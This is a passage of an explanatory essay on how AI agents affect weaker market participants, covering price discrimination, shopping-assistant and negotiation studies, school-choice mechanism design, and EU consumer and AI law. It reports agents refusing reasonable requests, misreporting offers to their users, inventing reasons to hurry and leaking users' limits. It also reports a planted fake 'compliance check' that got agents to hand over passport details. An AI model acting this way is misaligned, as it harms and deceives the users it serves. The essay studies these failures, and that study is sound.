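People without agents can be worse off even if they never deal with one. Suppose an internet provider charges $60 a month and gives $15 off to the 20% of customers who phone and threaten to leave, so it collects an average of $57 per customer. Then 80% of customers get agents that make the call for them. If the provider keeps the discount and raises its list price until the average is back at $57, the list price becomes $69. Customers with agents pay $54, and those without pay $69, which is $9 more than the old list price.

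If every customer has an agent, the same provider sets a list price of $72 and everyone pays $57. The people who used to pay full price save $3, and those who used to haggle pay $12 more. Competition could keep the provider from raising its list price, in which case customers with agents would gain at its expense and nobody else would pay more.

Agents could also narrow existing gaps. Sharp and colleagues suggest that public agents could fill in forms and claim benefits for people who now miss out on them. A cheap agent might do this about as well as an expensive one, since filling in a form doesn't involve bargaining against anyone. The results from Project Deal suggest that a cheap agent's user would still be at a disadvantage when haggling, however good the agent was by last year's standards.

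One proposal, "universal basic agency", would entitle everyone to an agent good enough to be useful, even if others had better ones. A government could run such an agent itself or subsidise private ones. Sharp and colleagues warn that relying on a single provider could weaken competition and make it hard to switch.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions another proposal, to give agents credentials so that each deals only with others of similar ability. This might suit people selling bicycles to one another, but a shopper usually can't choose a store's agent, and the store has little reason to use a weaker one. The paper says the problem is unlikely to be easy to solve, but argues that agents could greatly reduce the power online platforms now have over their users.

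### An agent that spends according to its user's wealth

A strong agent may still fail to do what its user wants. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University tested 13 models as personal shopping assistants in 325,000 trials. They invented 32 users who differed in their finances, jobs, health, recent life events and neighbourhoods. All were called Alex so that names couldn't affect the results. Each assistant could look up information about its user or read the user's emails.

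The users made the same request, such as saying they had a meeting in Chicago, and the assistant recommended five options from a fixed list of 200. Eight of the 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to richer users without being told to consider wealth. The table shows how much the average price of the recommendations differed between rich and poor users for some of the models. The flights on the list cost between $91 and $883.

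| Model | Flight | Health insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

Like the store that showed new parents the more expensive baby thermometers, the assistants changed what users saw but not the prices, so a ban on personalised prices probably wouldn't apply.

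It is unclear whether these recommendations harmed anyone, since a richer traveller may well prefer a direct flight or a better seat. Compared with recommendations made without any personal information, rich users' flights were $85 more expensive on average and poor users' were $51 cheaper, so some of the difference between the two groups came from saving poorer people money. But for insurance, nearly all of the difference came from recommending more expensive plans to the rich.

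The case against the assistants is clearer where users asked for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash ignored this request, recommending flights that averaged $336 for rich users and $128 for poor ones. The models seldom mentioned that they had considered anything other than price. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the largest gap came from one model and may not be typical.

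Hiding the user's financial information removed most of the gap, but hiding her job or neighbourhood usually did not and sometimes widened it, perhaps because the assistant then relied more on what it knew about her money. Letting an assistant read fewer emails could also widen the gap. Claude Opus 4.8's gap for flights was $248 when it could open only two emails and $59 when it could read the whole inbox. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that an assistant limited to two emails goes straight to the financial ones.

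No real people took part, and the lists of options never changed. Each test was a single exchange, and users were either rich or poor, which may have made wealth easier to spot than in real life. The researchers didn't measure whether users would have been happy with the recommendations, or try telling the assistants to ignore wealth. They also excluded some results because models had invented options or prices. The experiment shows that an assistant can steer its user without any seller paying for it. An assistant that earns money from sponsors would have another reason to do so.

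### Agents that reveal their user's limit

A user can largely prevent this kind of steering by naming a maximum price. Naming one nearly eliminated the gap between rich and poor for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In haggling, giving an agent a maximum price can work against the buyer. Zhu and colleagues told buyers' agents not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many did so as soon as the seller asked. Some sellers then raised their offers towards the budget, and some buyers' agents paid more than the retail price. Agents with larger budgets also bargained less, and the average discount was nearly 9 points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of that difference may arise because a buyer with a small budget can only complete cheap deals.

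Liu calculated how much such a disclosure reduces the user's gain against an opponent that takes full advantage of it. A simple program that followed careful rules won its user 70% of the available gain. When Liu added one sentence revealing the user's limit, every deal ended exactly at that limit and the gain fell to zero. Real opponents may take less advantage, because AI agents often fail to exploit a limit they know.

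Liu based the main test on the law governing human agents, who must follow their instructions and protect the confidences of the people they represent. The 17 models tested negotiated refunds, bills, rents and sales for simulated users. Depending on the model, they revealed the user's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. In 48% of all the agreements reached, the models accepted terms worse than the user's limit, acted without a required approval or revealed something confidential. The models were all freely downloadable and fairly small, so the leading commercial models may do better.

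Hidden instructions mattered more than pressure from the other side. In one negotiation over a refund, the other side's message contained a fake "compliance check" that asked for the customer's passport number and address. The agent supplied both, where a person might have asked why a refund required a passport number. Models followed such instructions in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained them.

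Agents can also protect their users too much. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models on tasks such as selling a car for someone who wanted $15,000 and would accept no less than $12,000. Nine models failed their users in at most about 20% of cases. Three others failed in more than half, mostly by refusing reasonable requests, such as summarising a user's own notes. Instructions and extra training that reduced leaks tended to increase refusals, and vice versa. Li works for Pine AI, a company whose agents handle phone disputes for customers, so he has both experience of this problem and a commercial interest in it.

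A user who worries that her agent will leak her spending limit could tell it that she has less to spend than she does. The agent can't reveal a limit it doesn't know, but it might turn down a deal she would have accepted. She would be hiding her limit from her own agent for the same reason she would hide it from a store.

### Judging an agent one cannot watch

A person may send an agent because the store's agent is faster and knows more than she does, but the same is usually true of her own agent. It may have read thousands of her emails, while she knows little about how it makes decisions or what the other side has told it. She can replace an agent that serves her badly only if she notices that it does.

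Project Deal suggests that many people wouldn't notice if they had a weaker agent. Participants rated the fairness of their deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals by Opus scored 4.05 and deals by Haiku scored 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Participants had seen their results from all four markets before ranking them, and real customers won't be able to make that comparison.

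Some of them may have had good reasons to prefer the Haiku results, since the two agents also bought and sold different things. Someone who gets a book she has wanted for years may not care that she paid $2 too much. But the ratings show that satisfaction is a poor test of how well an agent bargains. Peter, similarly, couldn't tell from the price of the piano how little of the gain he had received.

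People get better results when they take part in their agent's negotiation, but this doesn't remove the problem. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, with and without a simulated user whom the agent could consult. Agents with an active user earned 13.7% more on average. A good conversation at the start produced about half of this gain, while a user who only sent replies such as "I'll leave it to you" produced none.

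In 14.3% of the games with an active user, however, the agent misreported something to the user, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or invented a reason to hurry. For example, an agent might report an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. These failures were unrelated to how much the user earned, so she couldn't have detected them from the result. An AI judge identified them by reading both conversations, but the user could see only her own with the agent.

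The CMA warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and could steer people towards products that make a business more money but suit them less well. The more closely an agent adapts to its user, the harder it may be for the user to notice the steering. People may also lose the habit of checking and become worse at spotting mistakes. If users can't move an agent's memory of their preferences to another company's service, it becomes hard to switch even after they have found a problem.

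British consumer law already applies when a business uses an AI agent to mislead or pressure people. The Competition and Markets Authority says that on 30 October 2026 it and three other regulators published a joint statement on how existing rules apply to personal agents. But customers can't report steering they haven't noticed, so regulators may have to find such cases by testing agents themselves.

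A second agent could check the first, but it may have the same faults. Priyanshu and colleagues found that models from different companies largely agreed on which users should get expensive recommendations. Repeating the request with an assistant that has no access to personal information would be more useful. If the first assistant recommends a $600 flight and the second finds one for $91, the user can ask why the first costs $509 more. This works for flights with published prices but not for a negotiation, because the user can't see what a better agent would have got from the same seller.

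People seem to want some control over their agents. In *Choose Your Agent*, 44% of participants liked the advisor best and only 19% preferred the delegate, although the delegate was the only one that raised the group's gains. That preference looks more reasonable if an agent might be disloyal, because a user can reject an advisor's bad advice, even if she also rejects some good advice.

The CMA suggests that agents should ask for confirmation before taking high-risk actions and keep good records of what they do. Confirmation alone isn't enough. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, the simulated users had to approve every deal, and their agents still misled some of them. An app could at least show the user the other side's offer in its original words, next to her agent's summary, so that she could check the price herself.

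## Rules that protect the weakest participant

A personal agent may help someone keep up with a stronger opponent. Another approach is to change the rules so that the opponent gains nothing by being faster or cleverer. Frequent batch auctions remove the advantage of speed on stock exchanges, and economists have designed school admissions rules that remove the advantage of acting strategically. Where no such rule is possible, weaker parties depend on laws that limit what the stronger side may do.

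### Three pupils and three schools

Between 1999 and 2005, Boston assigned more than 75,000 pupils to its public schools with a procedure that economists call the Boston mechanism. Each family ranked the schools, and each school gave priority to pupils who lived nearby or had a sibling there. In the first round, each school considered only the pupils who had ranked it first and admitted them in order of priority until it was full. Pupils without a place then applied to their second choices, and so on.

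*Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) studies what happens when sincere families, who list schools in their true order of preference, compete with sophisticated families, who submit whatever list will get them the best place.

Suppose Tom, Nadia and Leo all prefer school A to B and B to C, and each school has one seat. Tom has top priority at A, and Nadia has priority over Leo at B. If all three list the schools honestly, they all apply to A, which takes Tom. Nadia and Leo then apply to B, which takes Nadia, and Leo goes to C.

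Leo's parents expect this and put B first. Nobody else applies to B in the first round, so Leo gets the seat. When Nadia applies in the second round, B is full, and she has to go to C. Her priority at B doesn't help her, because she truthfully put A first.

In 2005 Boston switched to deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley had described in 1962. Under this procedure, a school accepts pupils provisionally and can drop one if someone with higher priority applies in a later round. If Leo puts B first again, B accepts him at first. After A turns Nadia down, she applies to B, which drops Leo and takes her instead. Leo then applies to A, which keeps Tom, so he ends up at C.

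| Rule | Tom | Nadia | Leo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston mechanism, everyone honest | A | B | C |
| Boston mechanism, Leo puts B first | A | C | B |
| Deferred acceptance, whether or not Leo is honest | A | B | C |

Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for pupils, meaning that no pupil can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. An AI agent that could predict every other family's list would be very useful to Leo under the Boston mechanism, but under deferred acceptance it couldn't help him get a better place by misreporting. It could still help his parents find out which school suits him. Deferred acceptance doesn't change the schools' priorities, so a family that can afford a house next to school A keeps that advantage.

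### Who loses from gameable rules

The general result of Pathak and Sönmez concerns the equilibria of the Boston mechanism, where each sophisticated family has chosen its best list given everyone else's. The mechanism then assigns places as if the city had rewritten its priorities. At each school, all the sophisticated pupils, and the sincere pupils who put that school first, come ahead of sincere pupils who put it second. Those come ahead of sincere pupils who put it third, and so on. The equilibrium outcomes are exactly the stable assignments under these rewritten priorities. (An assignment is stable if no pupil would rather be at a school that has a free seat or has admitted someone with lower priority.)

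Sophisticated pupils all do at least as well in the equilibrium that suits them best as they do under deferred acceptance. Other equilibria can exist, but in simulations with Boston data, which equilibrium was chosen affected an average of less than one pupil out of roughly 3,000.

Pathak and Sönmez also prove that when a sincere pupil becomes sophisticated, she does at least as well as before, and none of the pupils who were already sophisticated does better. Families who understand the system therefore have a reason to want others to stay naive. Boston's West Zone Parents Group, with about 180 members, met before admissions to discuss strategy and advised members, for example, to rank a popular school first and a less popular "safe" one second. Its leader opposed the switch to deferred acceptance and asked for resources to help parents make informed choices. The group may have wanted to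 protect its advantage, although those resources would also have helped other families.

Many families did not follow this kind of advice. Nearly 20% of pupils listed two oversubscribed schools as their top two choices, and 27% of those pupils got no place at any school on their list. City officials backed the new system partly because it would reduce the harm to parents "who do not strategize or do not strategize well".

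### When sincerity is an advantage

This result assumes that each school ranks every pupil in a strict order. In practice many pupils tie and a lottery decides between them. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) shows that a sincere pupil can then gain by deterring competitors.

Suppose Nadia and Leo tie for the only seat at School A. School B has two seats, and two other pupils are certain to put it first, so it will fill up in the first round. Leo values A at 10 points, B at 9 and any other school at 0. If he and Nadia both put A first, he has an even chance of getting in, worth 5 points, and no chance at B afterwards. If he puts B first, he competes with two others for two seats, and a two-thirds chance of 9 points is worth 6. So if he knows that Nadia will put A first regardless, he puts B first and she gets A. If she had been a strategist with the same preferences,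 she might have given way instead.

Being predictable helps Nadia, although it badly hurt the coffee drinkers and the investors in the trust game. She in effect commits first and lets Leo respond, like the stronger player in a Stackelberg game.

In a mathematical model of large school systems with ties and random preferences, Babaioff and colleagues prove that on average some fixed share of pupils do better by being sincere, and another fixed share by being sophisticated. Among sincere and sophisticated pupils alike, many prefer the Boston mechanism to deferred acceptance, and many prefer the opposite. One advantage of the Boston mechanism is that pupils who only slightly prefer a popular school tend to leave it to those who care more. Field studies also have mixed results. Both kinds of family seem to have gained from the Boston mechanism in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in Barcelona, while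 pupils in Amsterdam did better under deferred acceptance. In one Beijing neighbourhood, sincere families gained more than sophisticated ones.

A strategy-proof rule therefore guarantees that the weakest pupil's result won't depend on how well she plays, but not that she will get a better school than she would otherwise. This guarantee seems more valuable as opponents become more capable, because the advantage of sincerity is easily lost. Nadia gains only if Leo knows she is sincere and has a good alternative to A. If other families' beliefs about her stay the same, she can never do worse by being sophisticated.

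### Making honesty obviously best

Strategy-proof rules protect people only if they answer honestly, and many don't. Kloosterman and Troyan (2024), in *Rankings-Dependent Preferences*, cite a survey of laboratory experiments in which 55% to 85% of participants reported their true preferences under deferred acceptance. They also describe a study of American medical students who had just applied for training posts through a system whose organisers invest heavily in tutorials. A significant fraction still misreported their preferences in a related experiment. An AI agent could be programmed to answer honestly every time, so switching to strategy-proof rules may not close the gap between people with and without agents.

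In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard, called obvious strategy-proofness. A rule meets it if, at each point where a participant could depart from honesty, the best possible outcome of departing is no better than the worst possible outcome of staying honest.

Suppose a lamp is worth $50 to a bidder in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Her best choice is to bid $50, because a higher bid changes the result only if someone else has bid more than $50, and the lamp would then cost her more than it is worth to her. But she has to work this out. She can't tell just by comparing the best case of bidding $60 with the worst case of bidding $50, because the $60 bid might win her the lamp for $5 and the $50 bid might win her nothing.

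Suppose an auctioneer raises the price of a lamp step by step, and bidders drop out until one remains. A bidder who values the lamp at $50 gets nothing if she leaves before the price reaches $50, and she can stay without risking a loss because she can still leave at $50. Above $50, she can only win at a loss. She can work this out without thinking about the other bidders.

A similar change works when people take turns in a random order to receive something. If they give a computer ranked lists and it chooses for them, the rule is strategy-proof, but Li found that only about 60% of participants were truthful under it. If each person instead picks from what is left when her turn comes, honesty is obviously best, since she takes the thing she likes most.

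In Kloosterman and Troyan's own experiment with such lists, participants ranked five real objects, including a backpack, a water bottle and a mug, and took one home. Only about 40% ranked them truthfully. Participants in groups that used the Boston mechanism instead were truthful about as often, and the two rules produced about the same total benefit.

Some of these apparent mistakes may have been sensible. On average, people who got the object at the top of their list valued it $2.87 more than before the allocation, while those who got their fifth choice valued it $0.69 less. If people enjoy getting their "first choice", putting an unpopular object first can make them happier. The evidence is mixed, because under the Boston mechanism the increase for a first choice was only about $0.60.

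A strategy-proof rule doesn't always have an obviously strategy-proof version. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that no obviously strategy-proof rule can always produce a stable assignment, so Boston could not have had both obvious strategy-proofness and guaranteed stability.

### What no rule can make safe

No rule for selling Erika's piano can make honesty the best strategy for both Peter and Erika, keep the sale voluntary, need no outside money and let every worthwhile sale go through. If the price depends on what Peter says he would pay, he has a reason to name a lower figure. A strategy-proof rule therefore has to set the price without asking either of them, for example by fixing it at $500 and letting each accept or refuse. The table gives the average gains per meeting over all the values Peter and Erika might place on the piano.

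| How they set the price | Total gain | Peter's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both name prices and are equally shrewd | $141 | $70 |
| Peter is honest and Erika's program predicts his bid | $167 | less than 50 cents |
| Fixed price of $500 | $125 | $62.50 |

The fixed price wastes the most, because it prevents a sale whenever both of them value the piano at more than $500 or both value it at less. But Peter keeps his $62.50 no matter how well the program can predict him. This protection works only if neither side chooses the price. A store's price tag also spares a shopper from haggling, but the store sets the price, possibly using her data.

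Group decisions can be strategy-proof if they concern a single amount. The residents deciding how much to spend on a playground could each write down a figure and spend the median, which is the middle figure when all are listed in order. If Rosa wants £80,000 and the other nine want £40,000, the median is £40,000, and she can't raise it by exaggerating, as she could raise an average. Nine fake residents asking for £20,000 wouldn't change the median, but eleven would lower it to £20,000, so someone still has to check who is a resident. With three or more unrelated options, any voting rule that involves no randomness and allows every option to win either lets one voter always decide the outcome or sometimes rewards insincere votes.

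Repeated dealings can hurt honest participants even when each round is strategy-proof. A shopper who honestly bids $400 for a television in one auction reveals the most she would pay, and the seller can set a minimum price of $399 next time.

Protecting people in open conversation is harder still. A strategy-proof rule assumes that each person already knows what she wants and has a fixed set of ways to report it. The assistant in the book experiment changed what readers wanted, and it could write anything. A reader could truthfully report her wishes after such a conversation and still do worse than if she had never had it. Designers can restrict conversations, for instance by requiring an assistant to present every product in the same table, but this also makes the assistant less useful to a shopper with an unusual question.

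### Europe's bans on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act prohibits two kinds of AI practice that could exploit a weaker party. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. According to the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, an authority must also show that the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Intent is not required, so the ban can apply to a system that learned to manipulate people during training, unless the manipulation was incidental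 and the company had taken suitable precautions.

The other ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. The Commission's examples include a toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* mentions another, an algorithm that targets people in low-income postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products.

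Few of the losses described so far would meet these conditions. Erika's program predicted Peter's bid but did not distort it. A reader steered towards a sponsored novel might lose only $2 worth of enjoyment. The European Commission says the number of people affected is relevant to whether harm is significant, but the effect on each person must also be material. The ban might therefore not cover an agent that costs a million shoppers $10 each, though it probably would cover one that talks a single pensioner out of her savings. Being slower than a machine, or easier to predict, is also not one of the listed vulnerabilities.

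The first ban also depends on identifying a forbidden technique. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an AI system can lawfully appeal to emotions if it is transparent and gives accurate information. In the experiments on political persuasion, however, instructions to use fear and guilt added little, and the most effective approach was to supply many factual claims. An authority reading those conversations might see only well-informed persuasion and identify no forbidden technique.

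There is a case for keeping the bans narrow. The European Commission reasons that the Act's heaviest fines should apply only to the worst practices, and other laws still apply. European consumer law, for example, can cover misleading sales talk even if it causes no significant harm.

### The average consumer

The test in consumer law is whether a practice is likely to change the decision of an "average consumer", described in European law as "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". An authority doesn't have to prove that anyone decided differently. Even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts the consumer's choice. This rule might cover the assistant that asked about a television's picture but never about its sound.

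Many people are less informed or observant than the average consumer the standard assumes. The standard is a compromise between protecting consumers and allowing free trade, and under it a weaker group is considered separately when a trader targets that group. It fits less well when an AI writes a different message for each person. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the average consumer's perspective may not help with highly personalised manipulation. A message designed to play on one woman's fear of debt might leave the average shopper unmoved. The European Commission partly accepts this and, for its own bans, allows authorities to consider the specific individual if the average is hard to apply.

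The standard may also overestimate typical shoppers. Most readers in the book experiment missed the promotion even when the assistant didn't hide it. That finding would not decide a legal case, because the average-consumer test isn't statistical. But in November 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Compass Banca* that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions. Courts could therefore give more weight to evidence from experiments in future cases.

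### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace the directive that contains the average-consumer test. According to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal keeps that test. Practices likely to affect mainly vulnerable people would have to pass a separate test, based on the average member of that group, if the trader could reasonably foresee the vulnerability. Personal circumstances could count as a vulnerability, so the scope is broader than the AI Act's list. The trade association techUK complains in *The Digital Fairness Act* that the related limits on targeted pricing define vulnerability too vaguely.

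The proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban interfaces that deceive or manipulate, including false claims that a product is nearly sold out. It would also regulate AI agents that make purchases. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, describes the rules. When first using an agent, a person would choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some, or none. Whatever the person chose, the agent would have to disclose any conflict of interest its provider has, such as a seller's payment for proposing a contract, and ask for confirmation.

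This would deal with sponsored recommendations better than a general label, because the warning would come at the moment of purchase. It would do less about assistants that steer richer users to expensive flights when no seller is paying them to. William Fry also points out that the ban on manipulative interfaces doesn't explicitly cover sellers who manipulate the agent itself, for example through hidden instructions on a product page. Sellers also wouldn't have to give customers' agents access.

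People who don't want to use an AI agent would get some protection. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act In Focus* (2026) reports that sellers would not be allowed to force customers to buy through an agent, and that customers could reach a human in customer service when other means had failed. National courts and authorities could order companies to disclose evidence about how their interfaces work and what effect they have. This could matter a great deal when customers don't notice their losses.

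Some members of the European Parliament think the proposal leaves too much to users, because addictive features would be on by default and people would have to switch them off. Kathleen Van Brempt, quoted in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, objects that an "off" switch hidden in the settings puts all the responsibility on the user. Like the Boston mechanism, such a switch works best for people who understand the system. Industry groups object for a different reason. Months before the proposal appeared, DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint Statement on Digital Fairness Act* (2026) complained that it would add rules in areas that EU law already covers extensively.

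The Parliament and the Council, which represents member states, must now agree on a text, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026). The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. Lawyers writing in Legal 500's *Inside The EU’s Planned Digital Fairness Act* (2026) don't expect that before the end of 2028.

### Testing an agent on its weakest opponent

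A safety test that counted people as players would start with games in which the tester knows what each outcome is worth to each player. Volunteers would play against the agent being tested for real money. Then an AI agent as capable as their opponent would replace the volunteers.

The main score would be the average payoff of the least capable participants. Testers should choose this group beforehand, perhaps with a test of reading speed or arithmetic, because some of the people who earn least will just have been unlucky. A second score would be the gap between the group's payoff and the replacement agent's. Erika's program does well on total gain but would do very badly on this test, because Peter gets almost nothing. Testers would still need to report the total, because an agent could eliminate the gap by refusing every deal.

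The test should also measure whether participants can detect a loss. After each deal, the tester could ask participants whether a better negotiator would have got at least $10 more, and compare their answers with the truth. The comparison should include people who lost nothing, because if 38% of them say yes and 40% of people who lost $10 do too, hardly anyone is detecting the loss. Satisfaction ratings can't replace this question, as Anthropic's office market showed.

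An agent that takes $10 from people who notice will probably lose some customers, so a tester should treat a $10 loss as more serious if nobody notices it.

Developers will be tempted to run such tests on simulated people because that is far cheaper, but the tests would be reliable only if the simulated people could be exploited in the same ways as real ones. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary did much worse when they trained it on the wrong model of the learner. A similar mismatch in a safety test could make an agent look harmless when real customers would lose money to it.
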